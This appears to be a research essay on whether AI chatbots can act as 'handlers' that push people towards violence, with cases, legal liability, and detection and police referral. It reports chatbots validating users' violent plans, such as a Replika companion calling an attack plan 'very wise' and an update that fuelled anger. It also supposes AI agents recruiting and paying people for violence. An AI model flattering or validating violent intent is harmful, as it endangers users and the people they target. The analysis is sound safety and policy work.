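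There is better evidence that this happens than for the other threat models, but the handler's effect may be small because the user wanted violence first. He also chooses a flattering persona partly because of what he already wants. If the persona objects, he can change its character or make another, which he can't do with a friend. Still, a modest push could matter when someone already wants violence, as in Chail's case.

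### The published persona, and Hall's warning

The best-known warning about chatbots and terrorism came from Jonathan Hall, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) reported that terrorist chatbots were already available, that their makers presented them as satire, and that they were willing to promote terrorism. In an earlier article, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) describes how one of these chatbots, posing as an Islamic State commander on Character.AI, tried to recruit Hall.

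Hall argues that chatbots are patient, friendly and always available, and that they focus on one person, unlike a noisy extremist forum. A lonely user seeking extreme answers, with nobody to contradict him, could therefore radicalise in what Hall calls a "closed loop". Many bots together could imitate a supportive group. They might also question users and pass the promising ones to human recruiters, though Hall presents this only as a theory.

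Hall also gives reasons for doubt. What a chatbot writes depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, and even a bin Laden bot will give a cake recipe if asked. Hall knew of no chatbot that anyone had designed to radicalise people. He noted that the internet contains a great deal of harmful material but little terrorism results from it. At the time he knew of only one case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had discussed an attack plan. By December 2025 Allen could list several more, but in most of them the chatbot helped with planning and there was no sign that it had recruited anyone.

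Hall thought chatbot radicalisation was the hardest problem AI posed for terrorism law. A user who says incendiary things to a bot in private isn't encouraging another person, so the offences that cover terrorist propaganda don't apply. He still found little evidence that Britain needed a new law, and suggested that if Parliament wanted one, it should cover software specifically designed to stir up hatred.

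Sources disagree about whether extremists have begun publishing such personas. Specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) said violent extremist recruitment bots exist, some run by malign actors and others created accidentally by sycophantic models. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that people in nihilistic online communities were releasing chatbots to do their work faster. Neither statement came with a public example. Yeo found no evidence of organised use. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns of extremists who build their worldview into chatbots, but its example is Chail, who made his own chatbot on an ordinary app.

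In ISD's test, Gab's Arya was the closest to a published persona. It validated and added to extremist claims in most of its replies, and its rare pushback came in reply to prompts about violence. People also have to find a published persona themselves. Those who look for an imitation terrorist are mostly curious, joking or already sympathetic, so a group counting its converts would have trouble telling them from people who were already convinced.

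### The automated handlers

Yeo's main concern is "agentic proselytisers", AI agents that would seek out vulnerable people, befriend them and keep the conversations going. An extremist could in principle use agents this way because they can plan, use digital tools and delegate work to other agents. Human recruiters can't do this for many people at once. Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, built his following through informal, personal chats on Facebook and Telegram, which took a lot of work.

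Fraud provides the best evidence that machines can take over that work. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst et al., 2026), a review of research on AI and radicalisation, reports that criminal groups already use language models for the slow grooming stage of romance scams. Victims often rate the AI as more trustworthy and empathetic than human operators. But it may be harder to talk someone into violence, because a scam victim thinks he is gaining a partner, while an attacker has to hurt someone and will probably go to prison or die. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether grooming by language models also works for extremism.

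Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer of RAND, an American think tank, asked in *Manipulating minds* whether an adversary could use AI to induce psychosis in many people at once. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, they concluded that the near-term scenarios are probably limited and that targeted manipulation of particular people is a greater concern.

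States already pay for violence through networks such as Foxtrot, so some operators have the intent and the money. No public case shows software doing the recruiting.

### The argument that a chatbot is already a handler

In the first two models nobody sets out to recruit the user, so it may seem odd to call the chatbot a handler. Michael Varga, a former US Army counterintelligence agent who now trains law enforcement officers, argues that intention is unnecessary. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, describes five mechanisms by which ordinary chatbots may radicalise people, and says that a "synthetic handler" can emerge without anyone programming it. His argument has roughly these premises:

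1. A human handler gains influence by getting the target to confide in him, finding weak points, reinforcing the target's view of the world and gradually isolating him.
2. Users become attached to chatbots, whose training biases them towards agreement, so a long relationship with a chatbot can work in much the same way.
3. The effect accumulates, because each extreme statement that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next conversation.
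4. Nobody interrupts. Outsiders can't see the conversation, and the user experiences the resulting beliefs as his own.
5. Resistance from other people helps to stop radical opinions from becoming violence, so a relationship without resistance makes violence more likely.

Varga's description of handlers fits the officers who befriended Nuttall and Carrick. It leaves out money, which influenced Cromitie more than friendship did. It also leaves out the handler's purpose. Hussain kept pushing Cromitie, which a chatbot that only agrees would not have done. This difference between a handler and a chatbot matters less when a user raises violence himself every night.

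Varga's argument applies to some products much better than to others. He writes that when a user expresses a grievance, "the system validates it". ISD found that uncritical validation was the main response in 49 per cent of replies from Nomi and 42 per cent from Replika, both companion apps, but in no more than about 7 per cent of those from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Gemini fell in between, at 24 per cent. The accumulation Varga describes also varies, since Claude's risk score did not rise during conversations.

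As evidence that secrecy matters, Varga says that every radicalisation case the authorities disrupted was at least partly visible to someone. But this would be true whether or not secrecy matters, because authorities can only disrupt cases that someone has noticed. Chatbot conversations are also less hidden than talk between friends, since the company has a written record. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, which Varga treats as his clearest example.

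His claim about resistance has weakened over time. In *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, an earlier version of the argument published in HSToday, he wrote that research identifies friction from family and friends as "a primary brake" on the move from opinion to action. In the July version, that friction is only part of the reason people don't make that move. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because McCauley and Moskalenko suspect that a lack of means and opportunity stops more people than a lack of motive. Even if a chatbot removed every objection, most people would still lack a weapon or a plan.

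Varga acknowledges that in several of his cases the attacker used AI mainly as a source of technical information, and that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. Tumbler Ridge illustrates the relationship he has in mind only if the lawsuits describe it accurately, and most of the chatbot's replies are not public. He also has a commercial interest, because his company developed CATDAMS, a product that monitors conversations between people and AI for signs of manipulation and radicalisation, and he recommends that platforms adopt this general kind of monitoring. His biography discloses the product. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his premises against data that other people collected, though it doesn't make him wrong.

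The evidence better supports a narrower version of the argument, that some chatbots can reinforce a person's existing movement towards violence. The University of Copenhagen (2026) quotes Milan Obaidi, who co-wrote the review with Kunst, as saying that AI does not create radicalisation "out of the blue" but can amplify it in people already at risk. According to the review, the evidence that this amplification leads to violence is mostly anecdotal, and no study has followed users over a long period.

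### What is left after subtraction

We can also use the human cases to test the comparison by asking how much of the handler's influence remains without the things text can't supply, such as transport, materials, a physical group and credible threats.

If Hussain had been a companion app in the Newburgh case, he would not have had the car, the fake bombs or the missiles. He could still have offered Cromitie friendship, religious arguments and a promise of $250,000. The friendship and the arguments had produced no action in half a year. The promise of money was more effective, but Cromitie had reason to believe it because Hussain lived like a rich man. The same promise from an app would be much less convincing.

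Officer A would lose even more. Without explosives, a workshop, a driver and colleagues who seemed to belong to al-Qaeda, he would have been a devout friend who approved of Nuttall's plans and lost patience with his fantasies. Nuttall would probably have kept dreaming about rockets. But text can supply information, and an RCMP expert thought Nuttall's drawings were only a couple of steps from a working device. A chatbot that corrected the drawings and kept him focused on one plan would have replaced some of what the officer did.

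Carrick's case involved almost nothing beyond messages. Ten weeks of friendly messages from two admirers left the lonely boy more absorbed in violence and led to a photograph with a knife, but he had not attempted an attack when the police arrested him. The Islamic State planners also worked mostly through text, but they could not have promised an attacker recognition without the organisation behind them.

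After the subtraction, a handler can still offer company, approval, permission, information and advice on whom to attack and when. In the known cases this was enough to encourage or redirect people who already had some interest in violence. No known case shows that it was enough to create that interest in someone who had none.

Threats are a partial exception, because members of 764 use compromising images to coerce children entirely through messages. A company selling AI companions has no reason to blackmail its users, but an operator running automated handlers might.

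### What software adds

An AI companion is also available every night, which no human handler can be. When Hussain went abroad for two months, Cromitie dropped the plot. This advantage lasts only while the user keeps opening the app, and someone who loses interest can delete it. On the nights when a companion is most useful to a would-be attacker, it may also be able to talk him out of the attack.

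Automated handlers could be dangerous even if they were much less persuasive than Hussain. Suppose a human recruiter spends 100 hours on each target and one target in 1,000 goes on to attack someone. Each attack then takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. A terrorist group would give up on such a recruiter, but software could hold all 1,000 conversations at once for little money.

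Kunst and colleagues argue that this could turn a rare event into a "potential mass phenomenon", because AI makes it easy to find the few people who are susceptible. That is plausible for an operator who is searching for them. But a billion conversations with a commercial companion are not an influence operation, because each follows its own user and they don't push in the same direction. They therefore don't fit the comparison in HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship*, which says that no influence operation before AI ever had a private relationship with every individual at once. The users of one product do share its flaws, however. If a model approves of violence under certain conditions, it may do so for every user who meets them, until the developer fixes it for all of them.

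A handler who wants something can benefit from waiting. Hussain's offer was still open when Cromitie lost his job, and an automated handler could easily keep an offer open for years. An AI companion with no aim of its own wouldn't benefit in this way, but a user could still turn to it first on the day he is sacked, and what it writes that day could matter more than months of earlier chat.

### Whether an agent could supply the rest

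AI agents might restore some of what the subtraction removed. Hall left them out of his analysis, and Yeo considers them mainly as recruiters. But if an operator gave an agent money, the agent could offer payment instead of depending on friendship, and could hire people to do the physical work that software can't.

Foxtrot would then be the right comparison, rather than Carrick's case. Foxtrot's recruiters hire by message, and they persuaded Natland within days without changing his beliefs. Such offers don't have to come from a human, but someone still has to get the guns and leave them where the recruit can find them. Each extra person may also talk, keep the money or turn out to be an informant, as all three of Lutchman's accomplices did.

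This is possible, but there is no known example yet. It also applies almost entirely to the threat model of automated handlers, since a companion company has no reason to fund violence. An operator who already has money, weapons and willing intermediaries can hire teenagers without AI. An agent would save his recruiters some time and keep them out of reach of the police.

### An illustrative estimate

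Even a very small effect could matter if enough people use chatbots. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that a companion has 10 million users, that one in 10,000 of them already intends a planned attack, and that one in 1,000 of those people carries it out each year:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 attack a year

With these inputs, the companion could add one attack a year in either of two ways. It could make the 1,000 people who already intend violence, like Chail, twice as likely to act. Or it could lead just one of its 10 million users each year, someone with no such intention, to carry out an attack.

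A count of attacks would not reveal either effect. If the average is one attack a year, chance alone will produce two or more in about 26 per cent of years. If the average rises to two, about 41 per cent of years will still have one or none.

Researchers could at least look for the doubling in a small group. By the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 requires about 23,500 people who already intend violence in each group, with and without the chatbot. That is hard but imaginable if a company could identify such people from their conversations. The conversions could happen to anyone, so the comparison has to include everyone:

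n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0000001 + 0.0000002) ÷ (0.0000001)² ≈ 235 million people in each group

No existing dataset links chatbot use to violence for nearly that many people, or includes a matching group of non-users. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion had 3,160 participants. At this rate, a study of that size would have to run for about 3,000 years to produce one conversion on average.

More data would not solve the whole problem, because many people hide what they intend. If 2,000 of the 10 million users had wanted violence from the start, rather than 1,000, there would be two attacks a year without any conversions. To rule that out, researchers would need to know the share of users who had privately wanted violence from the start to within one in 10,000.

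Changing the inputs changes which effect matters more:

| Assumptions | Attacks a year with no chatbot effect | Added by doubling the risk among those who intend violence | Added by converting 1 in 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-tenth as many users intend violence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ten times as many users intend violence | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten times as many intend it, and each is ten times likelier to act | 100 | 100 | 1 |
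| Starting rates, but one billion users | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth row has one attacker for every 100,000 users, which is closer to the rate of ordinary killings than to that of planned attacks. At that rate, the effect on people who already intend violence matters far more than conversion. If such people are very rare, conversion matters far more than the effect on them.

The size of each effect is just as uncertain. Under the starting figures, if the chatbot raised the risk among people who intend violence by 10 per cent instead of doubling it, it would add one attack every ten years. If it converted one user in a million, it would add ten attacks a year. It might also talk people out of violence. A chatbot that halved the risk among those who intend it, but converted one user in 10 million, would prevent one attack every two years and cause one every year.

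A conversion rate of one in 10 million may still be worth taking seriously, since other media may have had effects that rare. Allen gives the example of *Taxi Driver*. Many people watched the film, and one of them, John Hinckley, shot President Reagan to impress an actress who appeared in it. Allen thinks a chatbot is much more likely than a film to have such an effect, because it responds to what the user says. He may be right, though he gives no numbers. A survey of cinema audiences would not have found Hinckley, and we know about the film's part in the shooting only because investigators asked why he did it. Even then, nobody could say whether he would have hurt someone if he had never seen the film.

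## Who is responsible, and where the process can be interrupted

Courts have to decide whom to punish and who should pay damages without knowing how large the handler effect was. Someone who attacks another person is usually criminally responsible, even if a friend, a recruiter or a chatbot encouraged him for months. The law is less settled about liability for the encouragement, especially if it came from software.

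### The person who was pushed

Entrapment law exists to restrain the state, so it does not cover someone whom a private handler pushed. If an FBI informant and an Islamic State planner sent identical messages to two men, only the informant's target could claim entrapment, though the messages might have had the same effect on both. In *R v TL* (2018), however, which concerned a man caught by a private "paedophile hunter", the English Court of Appeal accepted that gross misconduct by a private person might in theory justify stopping a prosecution, but it let that one go ahead.

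Other defences rarely help. Duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, so months of affection and praise don't qualify. English law also doesn't allow duress as a defence to murder. Insanity requires an illness so severe that the defendant did not know what he was doing or did not know it was wrong. A delusion that a chatbot had encouraged might meet that test, but the chatbot's influence would not itself be an excuse.

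Courts can take a handler's influence into account more easily at sentencing than in a verdict, partly because a judge can reduce a sentence by degrees. The general sentencing guideline for England and Wales lists involvement through "coercion, intimidation or exploitation" as a mitigating factor, along with immaturity and mental disorder. The judges in Wuppertal gave weight to the fact that recruiters had taken in a 15-year-old. Mandatory minimums, such as the one in the Newburgh case, prevent a judge from reducing a sentence below a fixed term.

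### The person who did the pushing

American law protects much speech that advocates violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. The speaker must therefore intend the violence to happen soon. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court protected a protester who had shouted about taking the street later, because he had at most urged illegal action at some indefinite future time. Chail's Replika companion called his plan "very wise" eight days before he entered the castle grounds. Even from a person, that message would probably have come too early to count as incitement under *Brandenburg*.

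Prosecutors can also charge solicitation, which means asking someone to commit a particular crime, and which the Constitution does not protect. The federal offence of soliciting violence requires intent that the other person commit the crime. The Constitution does not always protect instructions either. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. An appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended to help murderers, a concession that a chatbot's developer would not make.

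English law does not require the encouraged crime to be imminent. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime if he intends to encourage or assist it, or believes both that someone will commit it and that his act will help. Nobody has to carry out the crime. But the Act does not treat a person as intending to encourage a crime just because encouragement was a foreseeable result of what he did. The Terrorism Act 2006 does cover reckless encouragement, but only in statements to the public, which excludes a private chat.

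Canada sets a somewhat lower bar. Counselling a crime is an offence there whether or not anyone commits it. In *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the accused must either intend the crime to happen or knowingly encourage it while aware of an unjustified risk that it is likely to follow.

*Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts suicide case, went furthest in holding someone responsible for a death caused by words. In July 2014, Conrad Roy, 18, became frightened during a suicide attempt and got out of his truck. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, was miles away and told him by phone to get back in, according to a message she later sent a friend. She had urged him by text for days to kill himself, and she did not call for help. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Prosecutors had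 to prove only that her conduct was wanton or reckless, not that she wanted Roy to die.

The trial judge based the verdict on Carter's instruction to go back, not on the long run of texts. He reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of events by getting out of his truck, and that the instruction then caused his death. *Carter* is therefore a weak precedent for blaming a companion for months of general encouragement. It is also hard to extend to attacks on others, because courts usually treat a murder as the killer's own choice. Prosecutors usually charge whoever encouraged it as an accomplice, which generally requires proof of intent.

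A chatbot is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. Existing law still covers someone who writes a persona to incite users or runs a fleet of automated handlers, because that person intends the violence and uses the persona as a tool. Police may struggle to find the person, but they would not need a new offence. The law does little about a companion chatbot that starts approving of violence without anyone intending it. A prosecutor would have to show that people at the company knew of a grave danger and disregarded it. General knowledge that some of a billion users will be violent is probably too vague for that, but a specific warning about one user might be enough. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over the Florida State University shooting, and Rinkerman (2026) discusses the civil and criminal liability questions it raises.

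### Suing the company

Civil claims can avoid the problem of intent by treating the chatbot as a badly designed product. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed at Florida State, is suing OpenAI for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs who bring design and failure-to-warn claims argue that the company could have made the product safer and didn't disclose a danger. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that the gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. According to the suit, ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

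*Reason* supports OpenAI's claim that it could not have known of the plan, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that didn't obviously come from a would-be murderer. OpenAI also denies having a duty to warn anyone. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person, but makes exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company has no comparable professional relationship with its users. But OpenAI's claim of ignorance would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because it had already flagged and closed the attacker's account.

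The widow also has to prove causation. Her complaint, which CyberScoop quotes, calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm". A substantial factor need not be the only cause, but a civil plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault. If a chatbot raises the chance that certain users will commit an attack from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it causes a third of their attacks. But a victim could not show from those figures that the chatbot probably caused the attack on her, because it would have to more than double the risk. A company could therefore be responsible for many deaths and win every case, unless the chat logs provided more specific evidence.

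Free speech is the other main defence. AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports the most important early ruling, in a suit by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using Character.AI. The judge, Anne Conway, refused "at least for now" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas in its replies. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, supported an immediate appeal and warned that civil liability in general can threaten free expression. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

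OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense in the Florida State case, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow disputes it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI company must pay damages when a user attacks someone else.

NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses them of failing to warn users and of aiding and abetting mass shooters. The aiding and abetting claim looks harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing the Islamic State used their services was not enough to make social media companies liable for aiding one of its attacks. That case concerned a federal statute, so it doesn't bind Florida's courts on state law, but they may find its reasoning persuasive.

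### Replies that challenge the user

A developer can interrupt the process earliest by changing what the chatbot writes. In ISD's tests, 36.8 per cent of replies from general-purpose chatbots combined a challenge with resources for the user, compared with 3 per cent from companion chatbots. Companions more often challenged the user without offering anything else, or changed the subject. Replika, for example, thanked an analyst for a pair of jeans after he wrote that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes.

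ISD argues that a chatbot that backs out of such a conversation protects the company more than the public, since the user can open another app and nobody has tried to dissuade him. The same objection applies to OpenAI's plans. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from validating the user, but also from trying to dissuade him.

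Developers can change how much a chatbot validates its users. OpenAI acknowledged that its withdrawn GPT-4o update had been "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", and that it had not caught this before launch. ISD wants Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to make companies test chatbots over long conversations and publish the overall results.

ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors made a related request on 3 December 2026, in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. They want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if he says he is only role-playing. Gavalas's story resumed after each of Gemini's interruptions, so a protocol that stayed on might have made a difference,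 though it would also catch some novelists who are only writing fiction.

A chatbot that challenges users can be wrong, too. It has only the user's account, and some people who say that a relative means to harm them are right. If James Gates's wife had good reason to fear him, a chatbot that insisted he was harmless would have put her in danger. A chatbot could discourage violence and suggest someone to call without judging whether the threat is real.

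### Limits on companion design

Lawmakers have started with AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours of continuous use that the companion is not human. California requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the companion is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. California's law also lets injured users sue.

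These protocols cover harm to oneself but not to others, so neither law would clearly have required Replika to respond when Chail wrote that he was an assassin. The reminders may also have little effect. Chail asked Sarai about its programming a week before the break-in, and Gemini told Gavalas several times that it was a language model.

ISD proposes that Britain bring standalone chatbots under its online safety rules, which mostly cover services where users share content with one another. The strictest duties would apply to any system with features such as lasting memory, emotional responsiveness and prolonged personal use, whatever its maker calls it. That makes sense because people also use general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT as companions. ISD also wants companies to disclose what behaviour they train for, and wants independent researchers to audit the riskier systems.

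Rules that restrict AI companions' warmth and memory would mostly burden people who were never going to hurt anyone. Companions relieve loneliness, at least over a week, and much of that relief may come from those two features. Someone who wants an uncritical companion could also switch to a fringe service like Gab's, or run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, where regulators could not easily reach him.

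### Detection across conversations

A user may write on Monday that he hates his manager and ask on Friday what time an office closes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system for connecting such messages. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a model writes a short "safety summary" that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. Sycophancy is dangerous because it lets a grievance build up, but this system carries forward a reason for caution instead.

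In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to people who might harm others improved by 52 per cent across separate conversations, but by only 16 per cent within a single long one. The company does not give the starting rates, so a 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent of responses, leaving 42 per cent unsafe, or from 80 to 93 per cent, leaving 7 per cent unsafe. OpenAI also designed the test conversations to be difficult rather than sampling real ones.

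The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A user who made a bitter joke could get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why. More fundamentally, the system has to look for signs of danger in conversations that people regard as private, and nearly all of those people are harmless.

### Referral to police

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for calling the police since it closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Global News reports that the company did not refer the account at the time because it saw no "credible or imminent planning". Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account, trained staff review it in context, and the company notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it would refer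 Van Rootselaar's account if it discovered the account today.

New criteria help with old accounts only if someone checks those accounts again. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the minister asked for a review of the previous year's flagged messages and Altman said one was under way. The minister also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

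According to Rijo, OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. OpenAI says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not published how many led to charges or how many accounts its staff reviewed. It plans to release a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including either number.

Critics want outsiders to have more control. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. An opinion article in The New Republic objects that the company alone decides what "imminent and credible" means. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that legal duties should replace voluntary promises. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, is more cautious. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says a high threshold "sounds quite reasonable", but that the public shouldn't need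 a minister to meet executives to find out what it is.

One case shows how hard it is to judge the results of a referral. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil spent about two months writing to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before they thought he meant to act. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, quotes a police chief as saying everything in the tip proved correct. Officers found bottles of unidentified substances in the man's house. He denies meaning to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

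A court released the man after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The Turkish report *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so the release did not clear him. By late September prosecutors had not charged him. His lawyer says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators can't tell whether the chatbot was encouraging him or trying to stop him.

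### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose a company has one billion users. Its software flags 90 per cent of those who will attack someone within a year and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and 1 per cent of the other flagged users to the police. These rates are invented and are probably better than a real system would achieve.

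| | If 1 user in 100,000 will attack | If 1 user in 10 million will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attackers whom the software flags | 9,000 | 90 |
| Other people whom it flags | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Attackers referred to police | 7,200 | 72 |
| Other people referred to police | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | 42% | 0.7% |

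The left-hand column resembles a search for any kind of killer, and the right-hand column a search for planned attacks like Chail's. With the same software and reviewers, about two in five referrals are right in the left-hand column, compared with one in 140 in the right-hand column. Both searches require staff to read about a million people's conversations a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already cannot keep up.

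OpenAI made 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than either column implies, which suggests that its filter is much stricter. A stricter filter spares many harmless people a police visit but almost certainly misses more attackers. The published results could mislead in either direction, because someone the police visit in time may never attack anyone and will then look like a false alarm.

The harm from a referral can go beyond a frightening police visit. Carrick's parents asked the police for help, and the police sent him an undercover officer who encouraged him. Unless the authorities have something better to offer a lonely person who talks about violence, a company that reports him may be replacing one handler with another.

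### Losing a confidant

People who know that a chatbot may report them might stop telling it about their violent thoughts. Some would then tell nobody, and lose a chance to be talked out of acting. There is some evidence of this risk from psychotherapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted rules like *Tarasoff*'s, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, and it may not apply to chatbots. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

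Companies have options between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a notification if the user seemed to need support. The prosecutors would accept referral to a mental health crisis team instead of the police. ISD wants companies to build ways of helping people who are not yet an imminent danger, with human specialists involved and independent researchers checking whether the help works. Any of these could still deter people from confiding in a chatbot, though probably fewer than the prospect of arrest would.
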